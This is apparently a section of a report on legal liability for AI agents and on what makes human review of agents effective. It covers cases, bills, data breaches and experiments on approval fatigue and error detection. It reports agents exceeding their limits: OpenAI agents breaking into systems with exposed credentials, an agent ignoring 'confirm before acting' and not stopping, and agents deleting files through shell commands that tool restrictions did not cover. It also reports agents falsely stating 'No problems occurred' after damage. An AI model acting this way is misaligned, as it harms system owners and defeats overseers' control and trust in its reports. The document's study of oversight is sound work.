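Lawyers commonly reply that courts already know to hold the business that used the software liable. The law firm Dickinson Wright bases this partly on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. It treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was acting for his own purposes, but a company cannot make that argument about a program it uses.

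The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After a death in the family, a passenger asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction after travelling, which contradicted the policy stated elsewhere on the site. Air Canada refused the claim and suggested, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

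Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. But the precedent is limited because other courts need not follow the tribunal, the chatbot only gave information, and no outside developer was a party to the case. Attribution was also easy, since nobody doubted whose website the answer came from.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. If an agent places an order or clicks "I agree", the business that uses it has probably agreed. But the act does not settle every dispute about what the agent was authorised to do. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Existing rules on unauthorised payments and cancelled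 contracts only partly fit such a case.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant keeps its other defences. The defendant can dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and it can argue that another company, such as the system's vendor, was at fault.

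Existing law is weakest where an offence depends on intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorization and lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000. As Dickinson Wright points out, intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking in. A current lawsuit may test the point. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the suit and points to its published technical report on the incident and its decisions to slow development and hold back a model.

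Claims that do not require intent, such as negligence (failure to take reasonable care) and product liability (a manufacturer's responsibility for defective goods), are more promising for victims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that the vendor of a hiring system was the employer's agent and could be liable for discrimination. The alleged agent in that case is the vendor, not its software. Neither court decided who should win.

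The legal reply convincingly rebuts the claim that an agent's autonomy leaves nobody to sue. It does not refute Matthias's argument about blame, because courts often order people to pay without finding that they did anything shameful. It is also much more reliable for identifying the deployer as someone to sue than for dividing a loss among the deployer, vendor and developer.

### Supplier terms

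Contracts settle in advance who bears much of that loss. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake. Such a clause binds the provider and its customer, so it does not by itself stop an injured outsider from suing the provider. But a customer that compensates the outsider may be unable to recover the money from the provider. If the hypothetical firm had signed these terms, it would be unlikely to recover the €48,000.

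Providers have a reasonable case for some such clause. The customer chooses the agent's tools, permissions and payment limits, and only the customer can check an invoice against its own dealings with the supplier. The word "solely" is harder to justify. A customer cannot inspect the model's training or correct a fault that affects thousands of businesses, and a small customer cannot negotiate the contract. A provider that never pays for such faults also has less reason to fix them. It would be fairer to divide losses according to what each side controls, with customers answering for the permissions they grant and providers for defects that recur across customers. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to require suppliers' contracts to cover security, logging, notice of incidents and liability, which is useful advice for buyers large enough to insist on those terms.

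### Two Senate bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced. The bill is not law, and it concerns only hacking.

MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill with separate tests for companies that operate AI agents and companies that develop them. An operator would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block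 operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

These tests would narrow the gap over intent, since prosecutors would no longer have to prove that a company meant to break into a particular computer. Much depends on whether the final text applies the word "recklessly" to the agent or to the person deploying it. Recklessness normally means disregarding a known risk, and it is unclear how a court would find that in software. Hawley avoided this problem in a newspaper article, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, by writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which gives a court a human decision to examine.

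The developer's test could discourage companies from measuring their models' hacking skill, because the measurements would be evidence of what they knew. The phrase "had reason to know" limits the advantage of not measuring. Disputes would probably center on "reasonable safeguards", because a developer could point to its precautions even after a damaging attack.

The bill's prospects are uncertain because Hawley's position is at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, according to MeriTalk. Other proposals would cover more than hacking. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could bring product-liability claims (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley,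 Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). On 7 October a House Democrat proposed draft legislation that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026).

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. It is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill covers agents that consumers use for shopping, social media and similar activities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it would let users authorize an agent to use their access and require large online platforms to admit the agent on the same terms as the user.

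In return, companies that provide agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which could remove those that broke the rules from the register. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) describes the result as a federal registry of trusted agents. Providers would also take on duties like those of a fiduciary, who must put another person's interests first. An agent would have to follow its user's instructions, avoid self-dealing, act with the care of a prudent person and keep auditable records. Providers could not use their terms of service to escape these duties.

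Warner said that "AI agents must be accountable to the people they serve". Software cannot be accountable in the sense of explaining itself and bearing the consequences, so the duties would in effect fall on the provider. The June draft would also have required providers to link each agent to the identity of its human operator, according to CyberScoop. This would help trace an agent's actions to its operator. But Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the introduced bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share a loss when an agent acts without authorization.

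Neither bill would change much for the hypothetical firm, even supposing that it operated in the United States.

| Rule or proposal | Status, October 2026 | Effect on the forged €48,000 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Existing US law | In force | The firm usually bears the loss unless the thief, a bank or an insurer repays it |
| "Solely responsible" terms | In one large provider's contracts | The firm has little prospect of recovering money from the provider |
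| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced 1 October; not law | Probably none, because the agent did not hack anything |
| AI AGENT Act | In committee; not law | Probably none, because the agent works for a business and the bill does not divide losses |

### Breaches in Spain and Australia

On 14 September 2026, the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) announced its first notification of a personal data breach in which an AI agent reportedly carried out the attack. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. It then looked for vulnerabilities in the application on its own, and the ones it found let it alter personal data and open invoices.

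The AEPD's account does not support the claim in Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* that this agent "went rogue". According to the AEPD, a third party appears to have used the agent to link the stages of an attack, and the use of a particular model does not mean that its provider was compromised or that the tool was built for malicious purposes. If a third party did use the agent this way, the case is not an example of a responsibility gap, because a person chose to attack. The remaining problem is identifying that person. The AEPD cautions that its information comes from the affected organisation's notification and still needs analysis.

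Under European data protection law, an organisation that decides how to use personal data must generally report a serious breach, even when an outsider caused it and has not been identified. Infobae's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente de IA* (2026) reports advice for such organisations from Francisco Pérez Bes, deputy director of Spain's data protection agency (AEPD). He said they should review both their credentials and their response times, because an agent that obtains an account or token with excessive permissions can move between services before anyone notices.

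Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI's agents targeted an Australian government website containing health information, one of a series of intrusions and attempted intrusions that also affected American agencies. No outside attacker was involved in the Australian case, and OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so it could not blame a customer or a vendor. Dickinson Wright adds that the agents bypassed access controls with exposed credentials they had found, and that OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties".

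When an agent logs in to a system with somebody else's valid credentials, the victim's records may show an ordinary login, and the victim may not learn of the intrusion until the agent's operator discovers and reports it. Accountability then depends on how closely the operator monitors its agents and how promptly it reports intrusions. Even a victim that detects an attack may not know whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that a swarm of AI agents had broken into its systems, and OpenAI reported on 21 July that the agents were its own.

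## What makes human review effective, and how often it is

Review is effective when the reviewer stops harmful or unwanted actions and allows the rest. An approval gate only makes the software wait for an answer. To answer well, the reviewer needs the power to stop the action, access to the relevant facts, the competence to interpret them, enough time and attention, and a motive to refuse when refusal is right. "What laws and regulators require" covers the separate question of whom the law accepts as a reviewer.

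### The conditions compared with those of Sterz and colleagues

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arrive at a similar list by asking what a person needs in order to reduce a risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects (causal power), knows enough about the situation and the possible remedies (epistemic access), can choose a course of action and carry it through (self-control), and wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

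| Condition | Nearest term in Sterz and colleagues | How the finance manager could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the action | Causal power | The payment goes out before her refusal takes effect |
| Access to the relevant facts | Epistemic access | The screen leaves out the account number |
| Competence | None, because it supports the others | She doesn't know the usual signs of a forged invoice |
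| Time and attention | Self-control and epistemic access | She has one minute for each of 400 invoices |
| A motive to refuse | Fitting intentions | Her bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly |

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions. They argue that a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so the other conditions already cover most of what competence contributes. Their reasoning is sound, but an organisation has a practical reason to list competence separately. The organisation can supply missing facts by changing what the reviewer's screen shows, but a reviewer who lacks competence needs training or has to be replaced.

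How fully each condition must be met depends on the setting. Someone who checks a program's recommendations on university applications may need only the ability to disregard them, while someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button.

### Two reviewers who would fail

Suppose a coding agent asks a developer for permission to run "python3 setup.py". She is experienced, careful and in no hurry, and the command will not run unless she agrees. But the command starts a program stored in a file, and the request does not show what that program will do, so she lacks the facts she needs to decide. She may know to open the file and read it, which would solve the problem for that request. If the agent makes hundreds of such requests in a session, she will not have time to read every file.

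Suppose a payments reviewer sees the whole invoice and the supplier's record, understands both, and can refuse the payment. Her employer measures how long each payment waits and reduces her bonus for delays. She still has the power to refuse under Sterz and colleagues' distinction between an unattractive option and a "pseudo-option" such as a broken stop button, but she lacks a good enough motive. A better screen would not help her as it would the developer.

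The two cases also differ in who deserves blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and that an effective overseer has fitting intentions as well. By this definition, the developer is not responsible for a harm she had no reasonable way to see, while the payments reviewer is responsible even though her review is ineffective. This seems harsh on the reviewer, but the employer who set the penalty would also be responsible, since the definition allows several people to be responsible at once.

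### The problem before AI agents

Researchers described these difficulties decades before companies sold AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the routine part of a job turns the worker into a supervisor but removes the experience a supervisor needs in an emergency. As Mitchell and colleagues restate her point, a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared to step in when it fails. For example, an operator who takes over only once a year has little recent practice when handling the hardest cases.

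Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People rely on the machine's answer instead of looking for information themselves. According to the research that Sterz and colleagues review, this is especially likely when the machine is usually right, because it is then rational to focus on something else. A long run without trouble can produce what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". Seeing the machine's answer first can also distort a person's judgement. A judge who has seen a defendant's high risk score may notice mainly the facts that fit it.

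The evidence is mixed. People sometimes trust machines too little and overrule correct outputs, and Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which human operators caught a machine's errors. More discouragingly, a review of 106 experiments, cited in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

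Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world and used such findings to criticise policies that depend on human reviewers. According to Sterz and colleagues' summary of the critique, there is little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them, and having a human overseer can legitimise a flawed system. Green wanted institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do so.

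Weak oversight can leave people worse off than no oversight, because an organisation that believes a reviewer will catch the mistakes may deploy a system it would otherwise have rejected. Green's demand is also practical, since a firm can give reviewers cases with known errors and count how many they find.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Approval rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then reported 97% in August 2026. Users may be approving requests without looking, or nearly all the requests may have been harmless. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they evidently do reject some kinds of request. Plans are easier to read than commands, but a user may also reject a sound plan just to get a different one.

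Experiments with planted mistakes avoid this ambiguity. In one, a research vendor working for Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions warned participants that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code.

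In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated personal assistant. The assistant took 18 actions during a day of emails, appointments and travel, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 participants had to allow or deny every action.

| Experiment | What reviewers should have caught | Share caught |
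|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command per tester | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Up to two silent defects per person | 39% (28 of 71) |
| Yan, group asked about every action | Seven unrequested actions per person | 60% (142 of 238) |

These shares do not combine into a general success rate, because the mistakes differed so much in difficulty. Even among the silent defects, participants resolved 8% in one task and 75% in another. Yan's figure also depends on what counts as a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the mistakes.

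All three experiments were artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Yan's participants could not lose money or private messages. People may take more care when they have something to lose. But Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have encouraged care. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish its result, which favoured auto mode. Auto mode's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier, much smaller test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded the agent's instructions.

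Most evidence from everyday use comes from reports of failures. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issue lists, where software users report faults. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, used an AI agent to label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

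Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative; six reports had both problems. So in most of these cases, the user was not reviewing actions at all. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and weaknesses in the surrounding software to 218, since a report could have more than one cause.

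The study is good evidence of how human review breaks down, but it provides no evidence of how often. The researchers started from reported problems and had no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so 105 out of 290 does not mean that review fails 36% of the time. A user who refuses a dangerous command has little reason to report it publicly. The collection also includes 83 reports of weaknesses with no demonstrated harm, and popular products with public issue lists will appear in it more often.

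### Power to stop the action

An instruction to the model is not an approval gate, because the model can fail to follow it. Yan describes what appears to be the inbox deletion at Meta. The user had told the agent to "confirm before acting", but it neither asked for confirmation nor stopped when she told it to.

Even a working approval gate may cover only one way to reach a result. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, restrictions on the agent's built-in file tools did not cover the commands it could send to the operating system. A user could refuse to let the agent delete a file with one tool, and the agent could still delete it with another. Reviewers need control over the effect, in this case the loss of the file, whichever tool the agent uses.

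The ability to undo an action is no more dependable. In cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. A reviewer who plans to check the work afterwards should know in advance whether each action can be undone, and how easily.

Lack of power may also affect how reviewers understand their situation. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and less causally connected to a crash. This finding is about how people felt, not how well they prevented crashes, but it suggests that giving someone a nominal role could discourage them from learning enough to perform it.

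### Access to the relevant facts

Most agents produce plenty of information, usually as a trace, a running record of the agent's plans, actions and explanations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people could use such a trace to find errors. Twelve employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that operated a web browser, on tasks such as ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices. Of the 31 completed attempts at the three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one of them, according to the trace, the agent had put three items in the shopping cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart held only two.

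Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. Shorter versions that summarized the overall process could hide an error in a single step. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study with another 12 participants, people found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. Even so, the increase in misplaced confidence is a reason for firms not to judge a new review screen by whether staff like it.

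An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for independent facts. Among damage reports that recorded the agent's reaction, Zhong and colleagues found that the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. The agent, or someone manipulating it, can also word requests in ways that mislead the reviewer.

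Zhong and colleagues propose showing users a command's actual effect instead of its text. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, where the user can see which files the agent altered, deleted or created before accepting the result. It also prompts the user for approval before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a password. In tests, agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes from the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interactions with the user. These results support the design as a way to show users what changed and let them reject it, but they do not measure how many harmful changes a person would spot in the list.

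### Competence

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more skill in the underlying task resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the direction is as expected. Experience with AI agents showed no such relationship. A firm choosing someone to review invoices should therefore give knowledge of invoices priority over knowledge of the agent.

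The researchers followed each attempt to see where it went wrong. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the compulsory tests. But in 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as repeating the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants examined risks specific to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they did not recognise what the evidence meant.

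A generic check can miss an error, as in one task where the agent had to calculate a customer's balance and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance. Choosing that test requires an idea of what might be wrong, and giving reviewers such ideas is a large part of how competence helps.

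Participants were poor judges of their own success. They rated their confidence on 43 silent defects that they had failed to resolve, and 34 of those ratings were four or five out of five. An approver's assurance that she checked carefully is therefore weak evidence that she checked effectively. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks.

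### Time and attention

Anthropic's experiment is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in people supervising an agent. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Some of the decline could reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who clicked fastest may have been more likely to get that far. But this alone probably doesn't explain a fall of more than two-thirds.

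Fatigue may also explain the 80 reports involving automatic approval. Zhong and colleagues argue that users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. If they are right, more approval requests can reduce review, because some users will respond by turning it off entirely. "Which actions should wait for a person's approval" works out how much review a given queue can support.

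Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Fixing a defect also takes time, so five more minutes would not necessarily have turned the failures into successes. Participants also spent more of the successful attempts not typing, 62% of the time compared with 43%. These pauses are consistent with reading and thinking, and a manager who measured keyboard activity might have mistaken the better reviews for idleness.

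A visible failure seemed to restore people's attention briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people experienced the second sequence, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It would fit the older research on automation, in which people become less watchful when a system performs reliably.

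### A motive to refuse

The user of a copilot has a conflict of interest, because they are responsible for checking the agent but also want the task finished. When Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, people reported checking less when they were in a hurry or when the stakes seemed low. A participant in their later experiment said the tasks had not felt important enough to justify more effort. Checking less can be sensible if the person is right about the stakes.

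Employers can create the same conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who must both prevent unfair treatment and invite only the strongest candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the recruiter can only remedy unfairness by inviting people whom the software ranks lower.

Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions can improve or weaken review. Reviewers who expect to explain an approval may examine the action more carefully. But if they have to file a report only when they overrule the software, approving an action is easier than rejecting it, and they may let through actions they suspect are wrong. A firm could reduce this effect by asking for an equally short reason for either decision.

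*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the problem to job design. Drawing on workshops and research into motivation at work, it suggests that people could be more likely to intend to do oversight well if the role were more satisfying. That is plausible, but of the five conditions, motive has the weakest evidence in the case of agents. None of the experiments described above reports varying what reviewers stood to gain or lose by refusing.

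### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. This is a stronger claim than that reviewers often perform poorly.

Their argument begins with the workload of supervising an agent, which requires a person to follow a fast, complicated stream of plans, tool calls and results while pursuing their own goal. Because the agent usually succeeds, the person rarely intervenes and becomes a passive recipient of information. They do less of the task, so their skill and awareness of what is happening decline. They then rely more on surface signs, such as a fluent explanation. Finally, if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, they may train later agents to produce whatever tired people approve quickly.

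Research on agents supports the part of this argument about attention and shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were the kind that people miss when they make that assumption about tests. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, and developers have described supervising agents as tedious.

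The claim that people lose skill rests mostly on other evidence, from older forms of automation and from people who used chatbots to write essays or think through problems. One of the essay studies measured reduced brain connectivity. Writing an essay with a chatbot is different from supervising an agent that moves money, and neither kind of study shows how a reviewer of agents changes over time. Mitchell and colleagues themselves present the effect on later training as a potential feedback loop.

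Fatigue and loss of skill need separate evidence because rest can cure fatigue but not loss of skill. To measure loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same reviewers over months and compare them with people who kept doing the work by hand. The experiments on agents described here each took place within a single session. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but a few such remarks cannot establish a general decline.

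In the main experiment, participants who used agents more often were no worse at resolving silent defects, although a group of 36 is too small to rule out a modest effect, and frequent users may have started out with more skill. Participants also improved with practice, resolving 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed.

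Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference in workload is real, but the improvement in the experiment suggests that people can adapt quite quickly if somebody shows them their mistakes. This seldom happens in ordinary use, where a reviewer who approves a harmful action may never learn of the harm.

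### Remedies, and whether they work

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and deployers to share the work of supporting reviewers, and recommend combining several measures. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, so the case for each measure depends on evidence from elsewhere.

**Making people think first.** A reviewer could record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. Research on other AI-assisted decisions gives this some support. Sterz and colleagues report that requiring people to spend time on a case before deciding partly counters their tendency to follow the machine's answer, but also makes them less willing to accept the system. A firm that adds such a step should expect complaints, especially if it does so for every routine request.

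To reduce how often agents ask for approval, Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent may do alone, running automated checks before human review, and reviewing related actions as a batch. In Yan's experiment, an automated filter cut the number of requests from 18 to 10 for one group. That group approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that answered every request. This indicates that fewer requests alone do not necessarily lead to better decisions. However, 18 requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the result is weak evidence about developers who face hundreds.

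A third group of 35 participants wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed everything. Yan added some people to the third group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. The participants' choices still help explain the difference, because an "ask" rule postpones the decision to the moment when the reviewer is busiest. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

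**Training and feedback.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI and learn which errors to expect. Sterz and colleagues cite earlier research in which exposure to a system's errors during training helped people detect them later, but note that such measures have had inconsistent benefits. The improvement between rounds in the programming experiment suggests that feedback may also help people who review agents. However, familiarity with the tasks may also have caused the improvement, and the experiment had no group without feedback for comparison.

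**Breaks, rotation and separate roles.** An organisation can limit the length of review sessions, move people between tasks, give the decision to someone who does not benefit from approval, and stop rewarding reviewers for volume. Mitchell and colleagues, who draw these measures from other fields, point out that some keep working after a reviewer's judgement has declined, because they do not rely on her noticing the decline. No experiment described here tests them on people supervising agents, but they are cheap enough to try. They would help the payments reviewer whose bonus falls with every delay more than any new screen would.

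**Planting known errors.** A deployer can insert a false request into the queue and see whether the reviewer refuses it, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A reviewer who misses it could be given a break, a different task or more training. The hypothetical firm might plant an invoice with altered bank details that its payment system will not pay. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the results to judge staff. Reviewers may also learn to look for the planted cases, which would raise their scores without improving how they handle real ones.

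## What laws and regulators require

Few laws require a company to show that its reviewers catch mistakes. Laws on human oversight instead impose one or more of four duties:

- to design a system so that people can oversee it
- to assign competent people to oversee it
- to have a person take or confirm a decision before it takes effect
- to offer a human reconsideration afterwards

Only the duty to have a person make or confirm a decision puts a human in the loop in the strict sense. A company can meet one duty and fail another. A developer might sell hiring software with an excellent override screen to an employer who assigns nobody to use it. Reconsideration can also come too late, as when a rejected applicant wins a review a month after someone else got the job.

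### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies its human oversight duties to systems it classifies as high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it falls within one of eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list covers an agent that screens job applicants but not one that tidies a company's customer database, even if that agent could do a lot of damage.

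Some systems in a listed area are exempt from the duties because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, this exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work. An agent that ranks job applicants will nearly always profile them. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026. Under these guidelines, employment tools may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

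The AI Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An American firm that uses AI to rank job candidates for a client in Paris would have to comply.

### Designing for oversight and assigning overseers

Article 14 of the Act is mainly a duty on the developer. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The developer can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate, the system must enable its overseers to:

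- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

None of these abilities requires the system to wait for approval before it acts. An agent that acts immediately could comply if a person can monitor it, halt it and reverse what it did, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. If an action cannot be reversed, the requirement that oversight match the risk gives the developer a good reason to build an approval gate, but Article 14 leaves that decision largely to the developer.

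The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the AI system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using it at work.

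The two articles cover power, facts and competence fairly well, but neither mentions time or motive, which effective review also requires. A court might read "support" to include enough time for each case, and might doubt that a reviewer has "authority" if she loses her bonus whenever she refuses. But these duties do not apply yet, so no court has ruled on either reading.

The EU AI Act makes the deployer responsible for choosing the human overseer, and authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the oversight duties. The opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) is therefore only partly right to complain that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. A stronger criticism is that the Act contains no measure of success. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements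 in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. A company could collect training certificates and screenshots of its stop button without learning whether its overseers notice errors. Planting known errors would be more informative, but the Act's articles on oversight don't require it.

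### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems in the eight listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The lawmakers said they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that companies need and the national bodies that assess compliance were behind schedule.

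Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which rewards developers who release early. This exemption may matter less for agents than for other products, because developers often replace the underlying model, and a regulator could well treat that as a significant change. Developers and deployers of systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

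The Omnibus also softened a general duty that affects reviewers' competence. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The separate duty in Article 26 to assign competent overseers still applies.

The amended Act mentions "agentic AI" only in a new Annex XIV, in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine. Being on that list does not make an agent high-risk. Whether the oversight duties apply to an agent depends on what it is for, as with any other system.

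### Two people for a face match

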